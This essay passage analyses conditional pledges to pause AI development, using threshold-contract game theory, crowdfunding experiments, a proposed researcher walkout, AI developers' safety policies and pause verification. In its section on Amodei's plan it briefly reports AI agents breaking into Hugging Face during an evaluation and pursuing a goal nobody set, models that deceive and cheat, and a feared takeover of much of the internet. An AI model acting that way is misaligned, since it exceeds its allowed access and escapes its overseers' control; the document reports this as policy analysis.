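### Eight out of ten

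A contract that needs all ten signatures fails if one party refuses, so an organiser might settle for eight. Suppose that all ten parties still gain 20 once eight have acted, and that signatories still receive 1 if the contract lapses. What a party gets now depends on how many of the other nine sign:

| Others who sign | If it signs | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly 7 | 10 | 0 |
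| 8 or 9 | 10 | 20 |

A party that expects eight others to sign and fill the quota does better to refuse and benefit without contributing. This is replaceability reasoning again, and here it is correct if the party's forecast is right. The payment to signatories does not remove the temptation to refuse, because they receive it only if the contract fails, and the temptation comes from expecting the contract to succeed.

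Tabarrok showed that when the threshold is lower than the number of parties, the stable outcomes are those in which exactly enough people sign. If eight of the ten must sign, there are 45 ways to choose the two who stay out, and every party would like to be one of them. Parties who expect the contract to fail will still sign, because they want the payment. But the contract can now fail because parties expect it to succeed, since those who think enough others will sign may stay out. If the parties cannot settle beforehand who will stay out, and all of them sign with the same probability, signing and refusing are equally attractive when that probability is about 77 per cent. The contract then succeeds 57 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent without the payment. So the payment guarantees success when all ten must sign, but adds only a few percentage points to the chance of success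 when eight are enough.

Requiring everyone to sign prevents free riding but gives each party a veto. If each of the ten parties has an independent 90 per cent chance of signing, a contract that needs all ten succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and one that needs eight succeeds 93 per cent. A party with a veto can also demand payment for signing. Once the other nine have signed, each of them stands to gain 10 if the last party does too, so it could demand almost 90 in total from them.

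For AI developers, the assumption that everyone still gains 20 when two stay out may be wrong. If one dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the two companies that keep building can undo the benefit of the other eight stopping. It also matters which two stay out, because eight small companies could meet the threshold while the two leading ones kept building. A useful pledge would therefore have to name the companies that must take part, and each of those would again have a veto.

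In Tabarrok's model, signing is the better choice at any threshold if the organiser can keep refusers from using the bridge. Nobody can exclude a refuser from the safety that a pause would bring, but the signatories could keep some other benefit for themselves, such as the results of joint safety research. In the eight-of-ten example, that benefit would have to be worth more than the 10 that a refuser saves.

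### Students, tokens and refund bonuses

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) measured how many people are willing to cooperate if others do. They had 44 students at the University of Zurich play a game once in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group, so it cost its owner 0.6 and earned the group 1.6. The students filled in a table stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three. In each group, a die roll picked one member whose table would count for real money, so everyone had a reason to fill it in carefully.

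Half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen gave nothing, whatever the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then cut back, and the remaining three followed none of these patterns. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) cites an analysis that pools this experiment with 17 replications and puts the share of conditional cooperators at 62 per cent.

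Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators in Zurich matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less. Fischbacher and colleagues expected cooperation among such people to decline over repeated games, as each gave slightly less than the others had. A threshold pledge with a fixed obligation prevents this decline because signatories cannot choose to fall slightly short. When every signature is needed, even the thirteen participants who gave nothing would have a selfish reason to sign.

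Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, let people choose their own thresholds by pledging, "I am willing to contribute if at least *k* people contribute in total." A computer then finds the largest group whose conditions are all met, and everyone in that group must contribute. If five people each insist that all five contribute, all five must do so, which settles the ambiguity in "I will if you will". Anyone who sets a high enough *k* also avoids contributing almost alone. Reischmann and Oechssler reported significantly higher contributions than when people chose whether to give without conditions.

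*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015), an earlier working paper on the same mechanism, reports an experiment at Heidelberg University in which 195 participants played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. In each round they had 10 points to keep or contribute, and every contribution paid 6 points to each member of the group. In the last ten rounds, 93 per cent contributed under the conditional rule, against 60 per cent under voluntary giving. In a second version, each participant had a one in five chance of getting nothing from the project and did not know who else was in that position. Among those who benefited, the rates were 81 and 53 per cent.

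When everyone knew the payoffs, at least four of the five members contributed in every group in each of the last four rounds, sometimes leaving one free rider. If four people each say "only if three others do" and the fifth refuses, none of the four gains by backing out, because the arrangement would then collapse. In the version with hidden payoffs, some groups collapsed near the end, when a member tried to free-ride on people whose conditions were then no longer met.

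The evidence on requiring unanimity is mixed. Reischmann describes earlier experiments in which it seemed to lower contributions overall. *Voting on contributions to a threshold public goods game* (Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer, 2014) reports that groups bound by a unanimous vote contributed significantly more than people who gave individually. A vote may help because it gives everyone the same plan to consider. If so, a veto alone would not have the same effect.

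Experiments on Tabarrok's payment usually use a refund bonus, which adds a percentage to each person's refunded pledge when a campaign fails. In the first, *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (2017), Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas tested bonuses of 25, 50 and 75 per cent and found that very large ones reduced the number of funded projects. Theory predicts this because people may come to prefer the bonus to the project. In *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses* (2019), they built a laboratory version of a crowdfunding site and found that bonuses raised the success rate from 30 to 60 per cent when several projects competed for money.

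In the 2021 study, Cason and colleagues gave groups of ten Purdue University students two minutes to pledge a combined 300 experimental dollars to a project worth between 20 and 100 to each of them. The 280 students could see the running total and add to their pledges at any time. Without a bonus, 43.5 per cent of campaigns reached the target. A 20 per cent bonus raised the rate to 60.5 per cent, and a 20 per cent bonus only for pledges made in the first minute raised it to 67 per cent. The difference between the two bonuses was not statistically significant.

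Much depended on the first minute. Without bonuses, campaigns that succeeded had raised an average of 209 by halfway, while failed campaigns had raised 129, and groups that did not cooperate early rarely recovered. Real campaigns seem to fail in much the same way. Cason and Zubrickas note that of some 265,000 Kickstarter projects that had missed their targets by October 2018, 21 per cent had raised nothing and another 63 per cent had raised no more than a fifth of their target. Cason and colleagues cite with approval Benjamin Franklin's advice that fundraisers start with the people they know will give, then show those names to people who might not.

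Tabarrok summed up this research as "they work!" in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026). He invented the mechanism and helped run some of the experiments. The results support his claim in laboratory settings, but Cason and Zubrickas wrote in 2019 that no crowdfunding site yet offered refund bonuses.

These experiments don't show whether an AI company would sign a pledge to pause. Participants played for small stakes, earning an average of about $21 in Zurich, €11.55 in Heidelberg and $26.25 at Purdue. They knew what the project was worth to them, and a computer carried out their pledges, so nobody could promise tokens and secretly keep them. They could also learn over repeated rounds, while companies deciding whether to halt a dangerous project may not get twenty attempts. In Heidelberg, contributions were about the same under both rules in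 the early rounds and were higher under the conditional rule only later.

The experiments are more useful for showing how pledges stall. A campaign that starts slowly tends to fall far short of its threshold. A small payment can get it moving, though some campaigns still fail. Because the participants were individuals, the results apply more directly to a company's employees than to the company itself.

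### A walkout by researchers

Many AI researchers worry about their work but continue it. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on LessWrong in May 2026, suggests this is partly because they feel powerless to change its course alone, and proposes a threshold pledge. Each signatory would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every frontier laboratory signed. The provisional list of laboratories is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work but do only safety research. The proposal is modelled on a moratorium in synthetic biology, in which researchers agreed to stop work they had pioneered on "mirror life" because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

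The post leaves *N* and *K* open. The first step would be to survey employees about whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, why not. Honest answers could endanger people's jobs, so the survey would probably need approval from a research ethics board, and therefore a partner such as a university. If enough people were willing, the organisers would build a secure website to collect signatures. The author wrote that they could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted it, so in May 2026 the proposal was a request for comments with no organiser.

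The pledge requires every company to reach the threshold, but only *N* people at each company have to sign. If 300 people at a company wanted a pause and *N* were 100, each could hope that 100 others would sign instead. The 101st person to sign would give up as much as the first, even though their signature wasn't needed. A low *N* is easier to reach, but a few dozen absences might barely slow a company with thousands of staff.

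Each company must reach *N* on its own, so its staff cannot leave the signing to people elsewhere, but the staff of any one company can block the walkout by not signing. Researchers in China are the most likely not to sign. They face the same risk to their careers as everyone else, and possibly government scrutiny and penalties worse than losing a job. Suppose that each of the five American-owned laboratories had an 80 per cent chance of reaching *N* and each of the two Chinese ones had a 30 per cent chance. The walkout would go ahead about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the pledge covered only the five. But leaving out the Chinese laboratories would also remove the assurance that they would not use the time to catch up, and the post asks whether Western researchers would still sign then.

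How much that matters depends on *K*. A commenter on the post estimated that the labs they trusted least, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, were two to five months behind the leader. The commenter concluded that a year-long pause would need people from xAI to join. By the same estimate, a walkout of a month or two could leave out some of the labs that were behind without letting them take the lead.

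Unlike the parties in the ten-party example, an employee takes a risk by signing, because managers who learned of the signature might retaliate even if the walkout never happened. The website would therefore keep names secret unless the trigger was met, and would publish only a count for each company under a label such as "Org. A". Signatories would still have to prove where they worked, and the post concedes that there is probably no way to verify a work email address without some risk of alerting the employer. Secrecy also rules out Franklin's method, since a doubtful researcher could see how many colleagues had signed but not whether anyone whose judgement they trusted was among them. Experience with crowdfunding also suggests that counts that stayed low for the first few weeks would discourage people from signing.

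Signatories risk the most if the walkout goes ahead, because they could lose their pay or their jobs. A researcher in the United States on an H-1B work visa who lost their job would have 60 days to find another sponsor. The post cites an estimate that about two thirds of the top AI talent in the country studied abroad, mostly in China and India, though some have since become citizens or permanent residents.

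A refund bonus would do little about these costs, because it pays out only if the walkout doesn't happen. It might also attract people who wanted the money and had no intention of leaving, which would weaken one of the main arguments for the pledge. The post suggests that even without a walkout, many signatures would impress governments more than earlier open letters did, because the signatories would have offered to give something up. Money set aside for lost wages, legal help and new visa sponsors would be better targeted, since it would go to the people who left.

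The commenter also suggested that AI progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would slow it less than the organisers hoped. The post's author replied that people generally thought the companies still needed their researchers, but accepted that time might be running out for a walkout to make a large difference.

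## What AI developers have promised, and on what conditions

A walkout would bypass the companies' managers, who have made their own promises since 2018. Almost all of these promises are conditional, and how well each one holds up against the argument that "someone else will do it anyway" depends on its condition.

Under an if-then commitment, a developer holds back if its own model becomes dangerous, whatever its rivals do. A release clause lets the developer go ahead if a rival has already done so without comparable safeguards. Under a conditional pledge to pause, the developer holds back if its rivals do, however safe its own model is. In the table, a dangerous model is one that has crossed the developer's threshold before the safeguards are ready.

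| | Dangerous model, rivals stop | Dangerous model, rivals continue | Safe model, rivals stop | Safe model, rivals continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **If-then commitment** | Hold back | Hold back | May go ahead | May go ahead |
| **If-then commitment with a release clause** | Hold back | May go ahead | May go ahead | May go ahead |
| **Conditional pledge to pause** | Hold back | May go ahead | Hold back | May go ahead |

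Only the plain if-then commitment requires restraint while rivals continue, so replaceability reasoning threatens it most. When the model is dangerous and the developer knows what its rivals are doing, a release clause and a conditional pledge lead to the same result. If the developer doesn't know, a release clause requires it to hold back until it has evidence that a rival has gone ahead, while a conditional pledge allows it to go ahead until it has evidence that its rivals have stopped.

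### If the model is dangerous

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company scaled faster than it could follow the safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

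In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. No company's promise depended on any other's. Each company chose its own thresholds, so one might have to stop at a level of danger that another considered acceptable.

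Holden Karnofsky described such promises in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. His formula was "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If necessary, the developer would delay deployment or development until the safeguards were ready.

The formula doesn't mention rivals, and people still disagree about whether Karnofsky meant that a developer should stop even if its rivals didn't. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought it would be strange to read an unstated exception for rivals into the formula. Another pointed out that the paper was mainly about influencing public policy and also discussed "escape clauses". Karnofsky had worried that patchy enforcement might leave responsible developers keeping their commitments while others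 rushed ahead.

Anthropic's early policies had escape clauses too. The 2023 version allowed for looser restrictions in an emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Under a broader exception in a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because the extra risk from Anthropic's models would then be small. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always said it might revise key commitments if others did not adhere to similar ones. He accepted that the policy had still made it easy to think Anthropic had promised to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

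An if-then commitment is hardest to keep when the danger that prompted it arrives. It requires little of a developer until a model crosses the threshold. The developer must then hold back what is probably its most capable and valuable model without knowing whether its rivals will do the same. In the two-developer example, when the gain from building alone was 12, a developer that refrained unconditionally ended up with −10 because its rival took advantage.

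When crossing a threshold triggers expensive obligations, the developer also has an incentive not to notice that a model has crossed it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, this was one of the arguments for changing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause.

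### If a rival is less careful

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) also bases its requirements on capability. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying a model with High capability, meaning one that could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous. A model with Critical capability, which could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, also needs safeguards during development.

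In a section headed "Marginal risk", OpenAI added a release clause. Another frontier developer might develop or release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. That could raise the risk to everyone, and OpenAI's own safeguards would then prevent less of it. If OpenAI could "rigorously confirm" that this had happened, it could adjust its own safeguards for that kind of capability, but only on these conditions:

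- OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support that claim.

The announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that releases a high-risk system, while the policy also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it. Outsiders can test a released model, but would find it much harder to confirm what a company has built and not released.

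OpenAI's clause is based on replaceability reasoning. If someone else has already created the danger, OpenAI's restraint prevents less of it, so OpenAI may relax that restraint. The rival must already have acted, and a forecast that it will is not enough. Two developers that both followed the clause strictly could not each justify relaxing by pointing to the other, because each would have to wait for the other to go first. They could relax only if a developer not bound by the clause acted first.

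OpenAI also allows the same reasoning elsewhere in the framework. When its internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. The three conditions do not apply to this assessment. A rival's carelessness could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI invoking the release clause or announcing a change. The group advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision.

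The condition about overall risk has the same weakness as the excuse of Glover's bandits, who each took only one bean from every plate. Suppose a careless release has raised the yearly risk of some catastrophe to 5 per cent, and five other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding 0.2 percentage points. Each could say that its own addition was not meaningful, but together they would have added one percentage point.

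The condition that OpenAI stay "more protective" than the rival keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but allows it to move most of the way there. If the rival weakens its safeguards again, OpenAI may do the same. The condition makes a lapse less harmful if it happens, but also gives rivals less reason to avoid one. In the two-developer example, B's promise to match A worked because A could not keep the advantage of building alone. A careless rival of OpenAI would keep some of its advantage, since OpenAI has promised not to match it fully.

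*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025) compares what the framework permits with its stated aims and concludes that controlling AI risks will take stronger measures than industry self-regulation. The release clause fits that criticism because OpenAI decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable and whether an increase in risk is meaningful.

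### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic moved further from unconditional promises in February 2026. It explained the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer do their safety research. Anthropic accepted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

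The company therefore separated the measures it would take regardless of what its rivals did from those it thought the whole industry should take. For example, it would keep its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, and publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It would argue for the more demanding industry-wide measures, but said "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

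PC Gamer said in a headline that Anthropic had dropped its promise because pausing was "basically pointless" while everybody else raced ahead. That is the equal-replacement version of the argument. Anthropic used the worse-replacement version, claiming that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe. This is harder to establish, because Anthropic has to be right that others would continue and that their work would do more harm than its own.

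Nor did Anthropic remove every promise to delay. An appendix on competitors sets out three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. | To delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
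| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it can. |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. |

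In this version, a highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. The promise to delay while in the lead can require Anthropic to use up its lead, but not to fall behind. If Anthropic is six months ahead and needs four months to make the model safe, it must wait the four months. If it needs nine months, the obligation ends once its lead is no longer significant, even though the model may still be unsafe.

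Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is close to a conditional pledge. Unlike most statements about mutual pauses, it is in a written policy and uses the word "will". But the condition is strict, because Anthropic must have strong evidence that every relevant competitor is careful. Suppose it has four such competitors, all of them careful, and an independent 80 per cent chance of getting strong evidence about each. It would have strong evidence about all four only 41 per cent of the time. In the other 59 per cent of cases, the promise would not bind Anthropic even though all four competitors were careful.

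Suppose Anthropic and one rival are equally advanced, and neither can show that its models are safe. Anthropic is not in the lead and its rival lacks strong safety measures, so nothing in the appendix requires Anthropic to delay. If the rival adopted the same policy, both could continue without breaking their word, as could two developers who each say "I will if you will". Under OpenAI's release clause, both would have to hold back until one of them went ahead.

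Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April it added that it might also pause in situations the appendix does not cover. Anthropic described the change as minor and made it after readers found the wording unclear. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases to make its models safer. This allows for a pause when developers are evenly matched but does not promise one.

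The definition of a highly capable model has also changed. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in pace, probably because of automation. Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It acknowledged that the threshold was difficult to define. Of the three promises about competitors, the two that require a delay depend on this definition.

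### If a more careful rival is ahead

OpenAI promised in its April 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This clause reverses the worse-replacement argument. If the rival is more careful, the extra harm from letting it do the work (*D* in the earlier inequality) is negative, so holding back can be better even if the rival is certain to finish and has promised nothing. If the rival would do 20 per cent less harm, for example, OpenAI should step aside as long as it loses less by doing so than that reduction is worth.

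OpenAI's stated reason for the clause was that a late race might leave no time for adequate safety precautions. But OpenAI itself would have to judge whether a competitor was safety-conscious, and deciding that one was would mean giving up the race. If OpenAI believed it was the most careful developer, it might never decide that a competitor qualified.

The charter covers a developer that is behind a careful rival, and Anthropic's most definite promise covers a developer that is well ahead. Neither applies when several developers are close together, which is when each developer has the most reason to fear that stopping would give the lead to someone else. Only a promise to hold back if rivals do too could help them.

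### If rivals hold back too

The leading developers have come close to publicly promising to pause if their competitors do, but they have not made that promise. When Hassabis said "I think so" at Davos in January 2026, he was giving his view of a hypothetical case and did not commit Google DeepMind to stopping its work. In March, protesters asked AI companies to promise to pause if the others did. A company that agreed would have risked little, since it would not have had to stop until its competitors also agreed to.

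Anthropic came closer to a conditional commitment in June. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, an AI system's ability to design and develop its own successor. Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers verifiably did the same. This is an expectation about its own conduct rather than a promise. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, treated the statement as raising the possibility of a coordinated pause, which antitrust law might prevent.

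A company that expects to do something can change its mind without breaking its word. Anthropic did not turn the expectation into a commitment when it revised its scaling policy in July, about a month after the essay. Version 3.4 repeats the February version's three competitor scenarios word for word, and none of the five changes that Anthropic listed concerns competitors. Anthropic still promises to match rivals' safety measures under strict conditions, but it does not promise to pause if they pause.

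In July, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* reported more than 1,300 signatories from nearly a dozen companies. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist.

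That headline attributes the request to the companies, though it came from people who work for them. It also overstates the request, since the signatories asked for the means to slow AI development, not for a slowdown to begin. Unlike the proposed walkout, the statement did not commit them to stop work, and it did not bind their employers to anything. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said, according to Axios, that survival required coordination to slow down.

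Altman said on a podcast around the same time that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare for new capabilities. OpenAI's agents had by then broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman was predicting what might become necessary, and he attached no condition about rivals.

### Amodei's plan

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out the most detailed proposal from the head of an AI company. It argued that developers must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident had shown a large group of agents pursuing a goal nobody had set them. Amodei feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

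Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study. He thought an extra year or two, if they used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing, as he defined it, would give companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm that they had, without halting training.

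The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require them to follow. The other two steps are requests. Amodei did not say Anthropic would slow down by a given amount if OpenAI or Google did. According to The New Indian Express, the step on authoritarian governments has four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The plan therefore includes a mutual pause as the most ambitious agreement that governments might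 eventually reach.

"I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman said in a public response quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He added that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks and that it would let in outside evaluators. He promised only the step that Anthropic had already taken, and he agreed with slowing down without committing to it. Still, Anthropic had acted first without any guarantee, and its main rival matched it within days. However, neither company would lose much ground by admitting evaluators, so this is weak evidence that either would pause if the other did.

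Musk and Hassabis supported the plan too, but the governments it depends on did not. The blogger Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had given Chinese readers some grounds for that view, since he also wanted stricter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment so that China could not use an American slowdown to catch up.

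Amodei supported regulation as well as voluntary agreement. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he wrote that regulation would be the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". It would therefore bind developers who had made no promise, at least within the United States. The article suggests a different motive, because rules that are expensive to follow would protect established companies from new competitors. Both motives may be present, since a company that wants everyone to slow down for safety can also profit from rules that hurt smaller rivals more.

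On November 30, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out in some detail. Frontier companies would have to:

- assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it;
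- submit models to tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with regulators able to block those that pose an unacceptable risk;
- admit embedded evaluators;
- wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work;
- stop training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

The last of these is an if-then commitment that the law would impose on every American frontier developer at once, so none of them could object that its domestic rivals would go ahead anyway. Amodei wanted a qualified government agency to set the thresholds and proposed no figures himself. He argued that self-regulation was not enough because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public. For the same reason, a pledge by most of the leading developers might not be worth keeping.

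Meanwhile, Anthropic began to do some of this alone. It adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*) and postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Diario TI notes that Amodei presented these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The wait he wants the law to impose on everyone is four to six times as long as Anthropic's own. That difference gives a rough idea of how much further a developer may be willing to go if its rivals must do the same, although a company trying out a new procedure might start with a short wait anyway.

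Amodei also relies on influence by example, which he calls a Race to the Top. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practices. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. This looks to him like a bad trade, because he considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate.

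Some critics think the plan does not go far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes it as more detailed and explicit than proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but notes that it stops short of a pause or a ban. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded by promoting a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control.

Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently" about safety, "we would stop". This sounds like a promise to stop whatever rivals do, but its condition is far more extreme than the one in Anthropic's 2023 policy. Anthropic would have to conclude that nobody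 could build AI safely, not merely that its own safeguards were late. Mowshowitz saw no explanation of how the company would recognise that point.

Only one of Amodei's three reasons concerns rivals: the fear that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first. A pause that included China would remove it. Mowshowitz asked Amodei to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would then be desirable, a request he credited to the writer Scott Alexander. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would still say no. At Davos in January, Amodei had agreed that a pause by everyone would be better for the world. If he still thinks so, assurance that the others would stop might be enough for Anthropic to stop too. But if the benefits of AI and his confidence in its safety are reason enough to continue, Anthropic would keep building even if every rival stopped.

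## Checking whether the others have stopped

A developer that promises to stop if its rivals stop must learn that they have stopped, or its promise never takes effect. It must then keep checking that they haven't resumed, because otherwise it may end up holding back alone.

Confirming the start of a pause takes the most groundwork. Somebody has to establish which data centres each company uses, how many chips it has and which models it is training. After that, inspectors mostly have to look for changes. But a company that left a data centre off the initial list might pass every later check while continuing to build there.

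### How much cheating a pause can survive

Return to the two developers, with a gain of 12 from building alone. They have agreed to pause, and A is thinking of building in secret. If B never finds out, A ends up with 2. If B finds out in time, it builds too, and A ends up with −8. Keeping the promise gets A 0. If *d* is the chance that B finds out, a secret project has an expected result of

2(1 − *d*) − 8*d* = 2 − 10*d*.

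This is negative when *d* is above 20 per cent, so A would do better to keep its word even if B missed three secret projects in four.

The required rate rises with *g*, the gain from building alone, because *d* must exceed (*g* − 10)/(*g* − 2). If *g* were 30, *d* would have to exceed 20/28, or about 71 per cent. When *g* is 4, as in the stag hunt, the threshold is negative and A needs no deterrent, though it still has to know what B is doing.

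Someone who expects the first superintelligence to bring its owner almost everything would set *g* very high, and the required rate would then approach 100 per cent, which no inspection system can achieve. Penalties can make up some of the difference. With *g* at 30, a further loss of 20 for a developer caught cheating would lower the required rate from 71 to 42 per cent.

Only discoveries that B makes while it can still catch up count towards *d*. Suppose B's checks have a 5 per cent chance each month of exposing a secret project. B then has a 26 per cent chance of discovering a project that takes six months, which is enough to deter A when *g* is 12. When *g* is 30, the project would have to last just over two years for the risk of discovery to deter A.

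Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. Three that each catch 35 per cent of secret projects would together catch 73 per cent if they fail independently. But a company that moves its work to an undeclared site could escape all three at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews and earlier research, sets out six layers of verification. It notes that researchers still know little about how to combine such methods so that they cover each other's weak points without creating new ones.

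### When nobody has cheated

Checks can also raise false alarms. A data centre handling unusually heavy customer demand might look like one that has resumed training. If B mistakes this for a breach and starts building, A will follow, and both will end up with −8 even though both kept their word.

Small error rates add up quickly. Suppose each company has a 3 per cent chance per month of setting off a false alarm, and the first alarm ends the pause. A pause between two honest companies then has a 48 per cent chance of lasting a year, and a pause among five has a 16 per cent chance.

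False alarms also weaken the reason to comply. If there is a one in four chance that a false accusation will end the pause, the value to A of keeping its promise falls from 0 to −2. With *g* at 12, the detection rate needed to deter A from breaking it doubles from 20 to 40 per cent.

If cheating is rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose 1 per cent of companies are cheating in a given month, and the checks catch half of those but also wrongly flag 3 per cent of the honest ones. Only about one alarm in seven is real. It would therefore make sense for an alarm to trigger an inspection before anyone restarts. If inspectors cleared nine false alarms in ten, the two honest companies' chance of getting through the year without a restart would rise from 48 to 93 per cent. Inspections would take time, though, which a guilty company could use to extend its lead.

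### What can be observed

Data centres and chips are the easiest things to watch. Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, come from a concentrated supply chain and use a great deal of power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty that relies on tracking these chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, power consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Governments already use similar methods for other purposes. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (widely used AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

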